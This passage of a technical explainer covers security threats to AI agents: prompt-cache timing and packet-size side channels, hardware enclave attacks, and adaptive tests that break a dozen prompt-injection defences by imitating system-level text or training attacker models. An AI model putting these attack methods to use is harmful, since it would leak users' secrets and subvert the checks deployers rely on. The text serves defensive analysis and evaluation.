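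Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the attack in the previous three years. It has since begun using a hardware feature that denies a script access to other customers' data within the shared process, and the company says it has improved how the detector handles long runs. Schwarzl and Pedersen say that neither this feature nor the changes to the JavaScript engine fully solve Spectre.

Side channels matter for agents that run code. If an agent runs a stranger's program in the same process as its policy check, the program may be able to read the check's secrets. Running the program in a separate process is safer, and running it on a separate machine rules out this kind of leak.

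### Shared prompt caches

Language-model services also use caches. A model has to compute vectors for every input token before it can answer, which takes noticeable time for long inputs. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a developer's system message, so providers store the vectors for that text and reuse them. A token's vectors depend on all the tokens before it, so the service can reuse them only up to the first token where two inputs differ.

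Reusing the cache makes the first token arrive sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) measured this on production hardware. With 2,119 tokens of shared text, the first token took 22% as long to arrive as it did without the cache, and with 1,447 tokens it took 37% as long. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) adds that the difference also depends on model size, load and hardware, so the leak is easier to exploit on some services than on others.

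If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at another's text and see whether the answer starts quickly, which suggests a match. Guessing a whole document at once would be hopeless, but an attacker may be able to confirm a guess one piece at a time. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, but 40 guesses are enough if each digit is a separate token and the attacker can detect a match after each one. According to *CacheProbe* (2026), earlier researchers showed that such attacks were feasible at major providers.

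The attacker has to know exactly what text comes before the secret. That is difficult with an ordinary conversation but easier with a standard form where only one field differs. In the invoice assistant, someone trying to guess an amount would have to reproduce the system message, the owner's request and the invoice up to that point. This is easier if a developer sells the same assistant to many firms, because much of that text is then the same for all of them.

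*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) compares three kinds of defence. One is to give each customer a separate cache, which stops leaks between customers but loses the savings from sharing. In the paper's tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, this kind of defence made ordinary users wait about 45% longer for the first token. Another is to share only text that a classifier considers harmless, but any secret the classifier misses is fully exposed.

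*Mirage* delays answers instead. A single timing measurement reveals very little, so an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same text, which ordinary users rarely do. *Mirage* counts these continuations, and once there are too many, it still uses the cache but holds the answer back until an uncached one would have been ready. It delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the rest arrive in a burst. The processor can serve other customers in the meantime, so the service handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches. In tests on three families of models, three published attacks did little better than guessing.

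Yan and Zhang call the defence provable, but the proof doesn't cover leaks through hardware or the length of answers, or what an attacker learns from the first few guesses, before the delays begin. *Mirage* also needs someone to decide which text is sensitive. Requests with a sensitivity of zero never trigger a delay, so a secret mistakenly rated zero has no protection.

Developers can also protect themselves by starting each customer's input with a secret random string that is different for every customer. In *Governing the KV Cache*, two inputs that differed only near the end shared almost the whole cache, while inputs that differed at the fifth token shared none of it. The random string would therefore prevent matches between customers, but it would also give up the savings from sharing, much as separate caches do.

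When a model builds the trust label into its vectors, as in ISE and *ASIDE*, the cache must compare labels as well as tokens. Otherwise it could supply vectors computed with the wrong label, which would damage integrity as well as confidentiality.

### Packet sizes in encrypted streams

An eavesdropper on the network doesn't need an account with the provider. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not their length:

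$$\text{size(ciphertext)} \;=\; \text{size(plaintext)} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If a packet holds one token, "Unfortunately" makes it ten bytes longer than "Yes" does.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone who sees only the sizes and timing of packets, such as an internet provider or a person on the same café Wi-Fi, could recognise the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98%, where guessing would score about 50%. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, at 71–84%, possibly because those services put more tokens in each packet.

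The paper also says that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could pick out 5–20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. This is a projection that the data can't fully support. The test included at most 11,716 unrelated questions, so it could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of one in 20,000. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms and at most 0.2 correct detections. Most of the flagged conversations would be unrelated to the topic, although the eavesdropper would still have a far shorter list of suspects.

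Other researchers have inferred more than the topic. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which a language model reconstructed plausible answers from token lengths. They also cite Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr's attack on services that speed up generation by guessing easy tokens in advance. This guessing is much like a processor's speculation, and it causes a similar leak because the answer arrives at an uneven pace that depends on its content.

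Providers can add random padding, send tokens in batches or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each of these helped but none was enough. Some providers have introduced initial countermeasures. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that when tokens are batched, an observer can often still estimate how many a packet contains and how long they are. An agent that doesn't need to show its answer word by word can avoid much of the problem by sending the answer only once it is complete. The invoice assistant could do this easily, since nobody watches it work. The total length and the time taken would still be visible unless the software padded them too.

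### Loops, errors and timing in data-flow interpreters

CaMeL and similar systems run the model's plan as a program and track where each value came from. Tallam and Miller point out that such a program can reveal a secret without putting it in a message.

A program can leak a secret through the number of times it repeats an action. Suppose an invoice assistant visits a supplier's website once for each overdue bill. The addresses it visits contain nothing secret, so a check on their contents would allow every visit, but the supplier can count the visits and learn how many bills are overdue. Similarly, if the program stops with an error only when the firm's balance is too low, anyone who can tell whether it stopped learns one bit about the balance. And if a step takes longer for some secret values than for others, its duration reveals something about the value.

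When a secret determines how many times a loop repeats, Tallam and Miller suggest stricter checks, a cap on the repetitions, or a single request that replaces many small ones. A cap limits the leak but doesn't eliminate it, because an observer who can distinguish $n$ outcomes learns up to $\log_2 n$ bits. A loop capped at 15 visits has 16 possible outcomes (0 to 15), so it can still leak up to 4 bits each time it runs. A single combined request hides the count better, provided its size doesn't depend on the number of bills.

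For errors, they recommend that each step return an ordinary result marked as success or failure, and that the program do the same work in both cases. For timing, they propose removing precise clocks from untrusted code, making sensitive steps always take as long as the slowest case, and running tool calls in a fixed order. They didn't test any of these measures. Removing clocks is probably the weakest, because attackers found other clocks in browsers and at Cloudflare. Making sensitive steps take a fixed time is sounder, but it's hard when a step calls a language model, whose answers vary in length.

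FIDES has the same kinds of leaks, since its proof of explicit secrecy doesn't rule them out.

### Promises that survive a leak

Side channels reveal data but don't make a model follow an attacker's instructions. A supplier who learned the firm's balance from response times still couldn't change the recipient of the email. A fix for prompt injection can therefore serve its main purpose, preventing attackers from controlling what the system does, and still leak data.

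| Fix | Leaks that remain | Promise that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Role tags, rotated embeddings, attention gates | Shared prompt caches; size and timing of the answer | Outsiders can't forge the trust label |
| Fixed plan | The same, for each call to a model | Untrusted text can't add a tool call |
| Data-flow labels (FIDES, CaMeL) | The same, plus the number, errors and timing of tool calls | No tool call breaks the policy |

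The promises in the last column hold only if the enforcer doesn't depend on a secret. The unpredictable field names that Choi and colleagues tested would stop working if they leaked. StruQ's filter doesn't have this weakness, because it deletes the reserved tokens even if everyone knows what they are. Leaked passwords and access keys are also a danger. An attacker who read the key to the firm's mail account could send email directly, bypassing any check on the assistant's tool calls.

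Promises about confidentiality need more careful wording. "The assistant never reveals the firm's finances" is almost certainly false if leaks through timing and packet sizes count as revealing them. A policy check can enforce a narrower promise, such as "The assistant sends financial figures only to the accountant." The developer can list the remaining channels beside that promise, with who could observe each one and what they might learn.

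Like Rowhammer, most attacks on processors matter to the invoice assistant only through its provider. Besides asking about the graphics card, the developer should ask what separates different customers' code on the main processor and whether the latest processor fixes are installed. The developer should also ask who shares the prompt cache, and can test the answer by sending the same long text from two accounts and comparing response times. *Governing the KV Cache* warns that this test is easy to get wrong. If the request that is supposed to be new is already cached, both responses arrive equally fast, and a leaking service looks safe.

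## Checking attackers who control the machine

So far, the developer of the invoice assistant has had to trust what the provider says about its own machines. A dishonest provider could lie, and an intruder who controls the provider's software could read every invoice. *Enclaves* are supposed to protect customers in both cases. An enclave is a region of memory, or a whole virtual machine, that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change.

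Intel's SGX, available since 2015, protects part of a program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. In all three, the processor keeps the operating system and other software out of the enclave and encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips.

### What attestation proves

A remote customer can't see whether an enclave is real, and an ordinary program could pose as one to collect secrets. *Remote attestation* is a signed report that a genuine processor has loaded particular code into an enclave. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes the chain of signatures behind it. Intel builds a secret into each processor and keeps a copy. It derives a key for the processor from that secret and issues a certificate for the key. This key certifies an attestation key, which signs the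 report. The customer traces the signatures back to Intel and checks that the report describes the expected code before sending any data.

The report covers only what the processor loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, points out that attestation doesn't prove that the code is correct, so a program with a buffer overflow can still pass. Attestation also depends on the signing keys staying secret, because anyone who obtains one can sign a report about an enclave that doesn't exist.

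### Foreshadow

In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) obtained such keys using only software running on the victim's machine. Their attack exploited transient execution, as Meltdown does, but the fixes for Meltdown and Spectre didn't stop it. It could read an enclave's entire memory even if the enclave's code had no flaws.

The researchers used Intel's attestation keys to convince a remote party that code was running in a genuine enclave, when it was running outside SGX under their control. They also extracted the keys that protect an enclave's stored data, so an attacker could change that data without the owner noticing.

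SGX made this worse by hiding which machine had signed a report, to protect the privacy of the machines' owners. Because customers couldn't tell the machines apart, a single compromised one cast doubt on the reports from all of them. Intel treated Foreshadow as a flaw in its product and issued updates to the processors' internal software, but operating systems and hypervisors (the programs that run virtual machines) also needed updates.

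### Plundervolt

A year later, in *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues made enclaves compute wrong results. A processor has to finish each step of a calculation before the next tick of its clock. At a lower voltage, signals take longer to pass through the circuits, so a result may not be ready in time. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented interface that let privileged software lower the voltage, and the researchers used it while an enclave was running. The attacker needed administrator rights but no equipment or physical access.

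SGX's memory protection couldn't detect these faults. When researchers had earlier tried Rowhammer on an enclave, the processor detected the altered memory and halted the machine. Plundervolt corrupted the result inside the processor, which then encrypted and stored the wrong value. Plundervolt used such errors to recover complete encryption keys, in one case within minutes. It also made bug-free programs access the wrong memory, because programs often multiply to calculate the address of an item in a list.

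Intel released an update that disabled the interface. It also added the interface's status to the attestation report and issued new attestation keys, so customers could tell which machines were safe. Murdock and colleagues warned that other power-management features might allow similar faults.

*VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis et al., 2021) then showed that a device costing about $30, connected to the chip that supplies the processor's voltage, could produce the same kind of fault on updated machines. Intel, which had already fixed the fault when software could cause it, replied that opening the case was outside SGX's threat model and that it would not address the issue further.

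### Devices on the memory bus

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Encryption should make the data useless to anyone watching there, but the server versions of these products encrypt *deterministically*:

$$C = E_K(a, P).$$

Here $P$ is a 16-byte block of data, $a$ is its address in memory, $K$ is the key and $C$ is the encrypted block. The same data at the same address gives the same $C$ until the key changes. A block of random data has $2^{128}$ possible values, so it will almost never repeat. But if a block can hold only "yes" or "no", an observer sees just two patterns and, after learning what one means, also knows the other.

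Intel's earlier SGX processors, built for PCs, didn't have this weakness. They varied the encryption with every write and kept a tree of counters that exposed altered or outdated data. Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra level of the tree covers eight times as much memory but makes the processor fetch more. Intel left the tree out of its server design. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the change was meant to raise the memory limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, a 2,048-fold increase that would have taken about four more levels.

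| Attack | Memory type | What the attacker gained | Cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Reading and writing of enclave memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | The attestation key of an SGX server | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Attestation keys valid for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a virtual machine under SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach an enclave's data through an address the processor doesn't protect. Johnson and colleagues had recognised this danger, and Intel's firmware checks for such duplicates when the machine starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that Battering RAM evaded checks of this kind, which run only at startup. The sandbox that Project Zero defeated with Rowhammer had a similar weakness.

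WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted data. A stolen key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the customer's data, according to the WireTap researchers quoted in The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025). TEE.fail extended the method to newer servers and took a key from a machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also has to control the operating system, and the attack takes three minutes.

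Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, so people writing threat models can no longer dismiss these attacks as too expensive.

### Whether the host's physical access counts

Intel and AMD classed the bus attacks as outside their threat models. AMD announced no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail. Intel (2025) did not plan to list Battering RAM or WireTap in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and its announcement on TEE.fail left that position unchanged. Intel did recommend an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In this mode, the processor stores a check value with each piece of data. This lets it detect altered data, but not an old copy that an attacker restores along with its old check value.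 The mode also does not stop an observer from reading repeated patterns.

The vendors had published these limits. Johnson and colleagues (2021) state that server SGX doesn't protect integrity against hardware attacks, and that its encryption protects secrets only from someone who sees the encrypted data once. Intel's current table (2026) rates confidentiality against physical attacks as "Partial" and protection against replayed data as "No". There is also a practical case for excluding physical attacks, because few people can open a server in a guarded data centre, whereas many can try to break into its software, and enclaves still offer some protection against software attacks.

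Customers had reason to expect more. The same paper by Johnson and colleagues begins with cloud companies that would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us". Murdock, Oswald and colleagues (2020) wrote in a magazine article about Plundervolt that Intel had designed SGX against attackers with unrestricted physical access, such as untrusted cloud providers. That was a reasonable reading of the PC version, which Intel said protected memory against hardware attacks. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) also blames exaggerated promises by the companies that use enclaves in their services.

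The same company usually operates the hypervisor and keeps the hardware. Under the threat model that *AMD SEV-SNP* describes, the customer distrusts the company in the first role but trusts it in the second. This makes sense if the customer fears an intruder or a remote administrator, but much less sense if the customer fears the company itself or a government that can compel it. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, lists maintenance staff and state surveillance among the possible routes to a server's motherboard.

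Some customers had no trusted party in charge of the machines. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain networks that let anyone join from anywhere with a valid attestation report. One of them, Secret, gave every participating machine the same master key, so extracting secrets from a single enclave exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

A locked data centre doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a stolen attestation key works on other computers. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to sign false reports for a machine elsewhere. The customer therefore has to know which processor signed a report and where that processor is. Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have been adding location checks or lists of approved processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse machines, but says that fixing the underlying encryption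 requires new hardware.

### Attacks in 2026 that needed no device

A threat model that excludes only physical access would still miss two attacks from 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The processor uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation reports, so a report that a machine has the latest fixes may be false.

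The other attack, Fabricked, let a malicious cloud host read the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* explains that the attack relied on the motherboard's firmware leaving memory-routing settings unlocked. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it. So Fabricked, unlike the bus attacks, defeated a protection that AMD had promised.

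The exclusions also cover more than physical access. TDXRay, a set of tools for a malicious host, traces which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses. AMD's *TDXRay* bulletin calls the techniques known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secrets. Flaws that are out of scope may still be fixed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that in December 2025 the company released updates for a physical attack on its security processor, although it had classed the attack as outside the threat model.

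### Trust labels and the host

Every fix inside a model gets its trust labels from the software that serves the model. Someone who controls that software can label a supplier's invoice as system text, give ASIDE a list that marks every token as an instruction, or switch off StruQ's filter. They could also add a sentence to the system message, change the weights or load a different model. So no fix inside a model can protect a user against the model's host.

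Whether a check outside the model can withstand an attacker who controls the model's host depends on who runs the check. If the provider runs both the model and the policy check, a hostile host can remove the check. If the firm runs the check on its own server and takes the accountant's address directly from the owner, the server can still refuse to send the email to anyone else. But the host could read every invoice the firm submits and return a false total.

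Despite this limit, the fixes can still help against a supplier who can only send an invoice, because that supplier doesn't control the host. But anyone who claims that a model's trust labels are unforgeable should name the people who can set them. These include at least the provider's administrators and anyone who breaks into their accounts.

### Attested inference on graphics processors

Attested inference is supposed to remove the host from that list. The serving software runs in an enclave on the main processor, and the model runs on a graphics processor with its own protected mode and attestation. The customer checks both attestation reports before sending any text. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA's first confidential H100 cards date to 2023, and Google announced cloud clusters that use them in May 2025.

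For the invoice assistant, this could establish that the provider's staff cannot read the invoices in memory and that the software labeling them is the version the developer reviewed. The second assurance holds only if the report covers everything that affects the labels, including the model's weights, the system message and any policy. If the enclave loads its weights from a disk without checking them, the host could substitute another model without changing the report.

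Attestation doesn't make a model more resistant to prompt injection. An unmodified model can still follow an instruction planted in an invoice, and the attestation report would look the same before and after it did.

TEE.fail showed how much the arrangement depends on the main processor. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads without enclave protection. They could present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to break into the graphics processor. One of the applications they defeated was a front end for a language model. A user of such a service could have checked every signature and still sent private text to a machine whose owner could read it.

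The attack required a key from a vulnerable processor, so it doesn't compromise all confidential inference. A provider that guards its machines and lets customers verify which processors they are using is much harder to attack this way. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so customers will depend on these precautions for as long as the hardware is in use.

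The developer should therefore ask the provider which processors sign the reports, who can physically reach those processors, how a customer can confirm that the two reports come from the same machine, and how quickly the provider would stop accepting a stolen key. If the answers are satisfactory, the developer can state in the threat model that an intruder who controls the host's software should be unable to read the invoices or change their labels, barring flaws like Fabricked. The developer can't make the same claim about the provider, which has physical access to the machine.

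## Testing a fix against attackers who know it

Unlike a hostile host, a supplier can only choose the words of an invoice. Only experiments can show how well a fix inside the model resists those words, and the results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to break the fix.

### Static and adaptive tests

A *static test* runs a fixed collection of known attacks against a defence and measures how often they succeed. It takes little effort to run or repeat. But the attacks usually predate the defence, and its designers may have trained the model on similar ones. In an *adaptive test*, the testers study the defence, develop attacks against it and revise them based on what works.

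Testers also differ in what they can see. *White-box* testers have the model's weights and can calculate how a small change in the text would affect the output. *Black-box* testers can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with the probabilities of the alternatives. A supplier usually sees even less, because the invoice assistant doesn't reply to suppliers. But a supplier who finds out which model the assistant uses may be able to rent or download the same one and practise attacks on it.

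A set of attacks written by people is still a static test if they wrote them against a different system. *LLMail-Inject* collects injections that people submitted to a public contest. In *Heads of Security*, 2.85% of a sample of 4,000 succeeded against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B. That rate makes the model look fairly safe, but an attacker trained against it succeeded in 95% of cases on another benchmark.

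### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), which reports adaptive tests of twelve defences. They used three kinds of automated attack, all of which repeatedly propose a text, score the result and revise it. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

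| Kind of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: markers or reminders in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | ASR above 95% |
| | RPO | ASR 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | ASR 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | ASR 100% |
| Filtering by a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | ASR above 90% |
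| | PIGuard | ASR 71% |
| Secret knowledge: a hidden check for signs of injection | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| | MELON | ASR 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The other ten defenses target prompt injection, and some of the filters among them also target jailbreaks.

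Static tests can be very misleading. Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign built on Llama 3.3 70B, had an attack success rate of 2% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% when researchers searched for new ones.

The attacks on the trained models mostly worked by imitating system-level text. StruQ's filter can't remove an authoritative style, and Ye and colleagues found that such a style can outweigh the tag. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the main contributors to the study, had helped design StruQ.

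Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image recognition, where training a model on a fixed set of manipulated pictures gave little protection against new ones. Training helped only when every step included a search for the most damaging manipulation, and it protected only against the kinds of manipulation included in the search.

Some of the testers had advantages that a supplier wouldn't have. For example, the automated attack on the filters received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But secrecy protected MELON only a little, since an attack that used no knowledge of the defence already succeeded 76% of the time.

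The human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried. On a selected subset of those scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any of several hundred people broke it. But real attackers can also share what they find, so a vendor who has tested only with automated attacks has probably missed some attacks that work.

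The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Many studies use another language model to judge whether an attack worked, but text that fools the target model can also fool the model judging the attack.

The twelve attack success rates aren't a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test procedure, and those procedures differ. They also set no tight limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A weak defence may still stop people who copy known attacks, and the researchers consider filters useful for this.

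The study did not test rotated embeddings, role vectors, attention gates or checks outside the model such as CaMeL, which several of its authors had worked on. It therefore doesn't show that every defence fails, but it is a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate from a static test, especially for a defence of one of the four kinds it did test.

### Attention gates under black-box attack

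*Heads of Security*, published a year later, includes the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues had called for. The paper trains a small language model to write injections, rewarding the model whenever the target carries out the attacker's action. It uses 310 cases from *InjecAgent*, a benchmark for agents that use tools, for training and 100 others for testing. An attack counts as successful if the target's first tool call is to the tool the attacker wanted.

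They repeated this for several targets and then tried every attacker on every defence. The last column of the table gives the highest success rate.

| Model | Defence | ASR, fixed attacks | Highest ASR, trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 0% | 97% |
| | SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| | Attention gates | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 16% | 99% |
| | SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| | Attention gates | 0% | 1% |

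The fixed attacks showed no difference between the three versions of GPT-OSS-20B. The label "None" is slightly misleading for that model, because OpenAI had already trained it to follow an instruction hierarchy. The 97% therefore shows how such training holds up without any other defense.

The gates clearly did best, but the 10% against them came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained against the gates reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. Better training might produce a stronger attacker, so part of the gates' advantage may come from the limits of this method.

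The 10% also applies only when the model is set to medium effort. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before acting. At low effort, one attacker succeeded against the gated model in 36% of cases. The gates still helped a great deal, since the highest success rates at low effort were 82% with SecAlign and 100% without a defence. But a developer who chooses low effort to save money can't rely on the 10% figure.

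An attacker trained against one model sometimes succeeds against another. An attacker trained against the SecAlign version of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 91% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 75% against GPT-OSS-120B, but never against Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5. This doesn't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 are secure, because the attacker wasn't trained against them.

### The cost of a white-box attack

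For the white-box test, the researchers had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improve an existing attack against the gated GPT-OSS-20B. It produced 50 versions of the attack, and the best succeeded on three of six practice cases. They then ran that version on 100 new cases from AgentDojo and the 100 from InjecAgent. They had chosen AgentDojo cases in which a standard fixed attack failed against all three versions of the model.

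The attack needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% ASR against the gates as against the other two versions. On AgentDojo, it took about $6\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per case, compared with $2.2$–$2.3\times10^{16}$. To convert this into time, assume that a graphics processor sustains $10^{15}$ operations per second:

$$\frac{6\times10^{16}\ \text{operations}}{10^{15}\ \text{operations per second}} = 60\ \text{seconds}.$$

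The gates thus increased the time needed for an attack from about 22 seconds to a minute. Real programs seldom use a chip's full speed, but even at a tenth of that speed the attack would take ten minutes. In cryptography, a designer can double the work of guessing a key by adding one bit, so a threefold increase is equivalent to adding about 1.6 bits. Nasr and colleagues argue that even a defence that takes a cluster of graphics processors 24 hours to defeat doesn't provide the kind of security that cryptography does.

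With $10^{17}$ operations per case, or 100 seconds at the same speed, the attack succeeded in 90% of InjecAgent cases against the gates. It succeeded in 95% without a defence and 100% with SecAlign. These figures count a case as broken if any text found during the search worked. The text the attack finally selected worked against the gates in 84% of cases.

Before GPT-5.6 Sol improved it, the attack had succeeded against the gates in only 2% of the same InjecAgent cases with the same amount of computation. The new version also raised the success rate against the undefended model from 31% to 95%, so not all of the improvement came from adapting to the gates. Still, researchers who had tested only the original attack could have reported that their defence withstood a white-box attacker 98% of the time.

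On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could run only 20 cases, with up to 50 times as much computation for each. The attack succeeded in 12 cases without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates. The one-case difference between the two defences could easily be due to chance.

White-box access is realistic here because the researchers have published their gated models. Anyone who deploys one should assume that attackers can practise on an exact copy. A provider can prevent this by keeping its weights private, unless someone steals them.

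The researchers were testing their own defence. They put real effort into attacking it and published unfavourable results, but they chose the attacks and decided when to stop, and outsiders may find more effective ones. Meta SecAlign has now failed in tests by two outside teams using different methods, which is stronger evidence about that defence than any single result is about the gates.

### Agents that are too broken to attack

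A low ASR can also mean that the agent no longer works. A model that can't call tools can't send emails for an attacker or for its owner. Researchers therefore report *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks completed, alongside the ASR.

*Heads of Security* trained several versions of SecAlign and of the gates, each balancing security and utility differently. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B on AgentDojo with fixed attacks, using the pair of versions, one of each defence, with the closest attack success rates (ASRs).

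| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| SecAlign | 60.0% | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| ASIDE | 9.5% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention gates | 65.3% | 64.8% | 2.1% |

ASIDE had the lowest attack success rate and was almost useless, because the model had stopped producing working tool calls. On two other benchmarks, AgentDyn and LLMail-Inject, it completed less than 1% of the tasks. The researchers had tried several ways of adapting ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B and kept the one that did best on ASIDE's original benchmarks. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, so a careless implementation seems unlikely.

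The training, rather than the rotation itself, may have damaged the model's ability to call tools. ASIDE retrains all of the model's weights, and here it did so on simple exchanges with a single request. Training that included tool calls might fix this, but until someone has a working agent with rotated embeddings, an adaptive test on agent tasks would reveal little about how well the rotation protects agents.

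SecAlign's results on InjecAgent had a similar problem. Its own evaluation reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5% for the Llama version. When *Heads of Security* recreated that setup, 90–95% of the model's outputs on its 100 test cases were invalid, and the scoring counted each as a failed attack. With the model's normal format for tool calls, the ASR was 5%.

Damage to a model's other abilities may show up only with some prompt formats. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, SecAlign hardly changed Llama's score when the prompt contained only the question. When five worked examples came first in the same message, Llama scored 16.1% with SecAlign, 54.8% with the gates and 56.3% with no defence. With SecAlign, it often answered one of the examples instead of the question. When each example had its own turn in the conversation, as in the SecAlign team's tests, its score with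 SecAlign rose to 54.0%. A developer therefore has to test a defence with the prompts the product will use.

The gates also reduced the share of tasks Llama completed on AgentDyn, where every task includes a helpful instruction from a third party, from 33.7% to 18.3%. A defence that teaches a model to ignore instructions in tool results should lower that share, but this can't fully explain the drop, because SecAlign has the same aim and raised the share to 41.7%.

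### Figures for current models

Companies now publish injection results for their own models. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for the invoice assistant, and it implies that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded.

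The attack success rate in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Later models did far better. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that single attempts in computer use succeeded about 0.4% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected organisations in April. In web browsing without safeguards, the rate was 0.68% (one success in 148), down from 80.41% for Opus 4.6. In coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

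Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. Both statements compare models but don't show how likely an attack is to succeed against a particular product. They also date quickly, since Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

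Outsiders have tested some recent commercial models as well. *Heads of Security* trained an attacker against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The fixed InjecAgent attacks never worked on it, but the trained attacker succeeded in 36% of cases at medium reasoning effort. The paper also cites a large public competition from 2026 in which Claude and GPT models resisted injection much better than the leading open models. These tests used different tasks and attackers, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

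### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. At the 2.9% implied by OpenAI's figure for indirect injection, an attacker would have an even chance after sending 24 invoices, which costs almost nothing, and a 95% chance after sending 100.

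Real attempts are not fully independent, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. With a 17.8% chance per attempt, the formula predicts an 86% chance of success after ten attempts. But according to VentureBeat, the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some tasks were probably much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on the hard ones kept failing. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance the next time.

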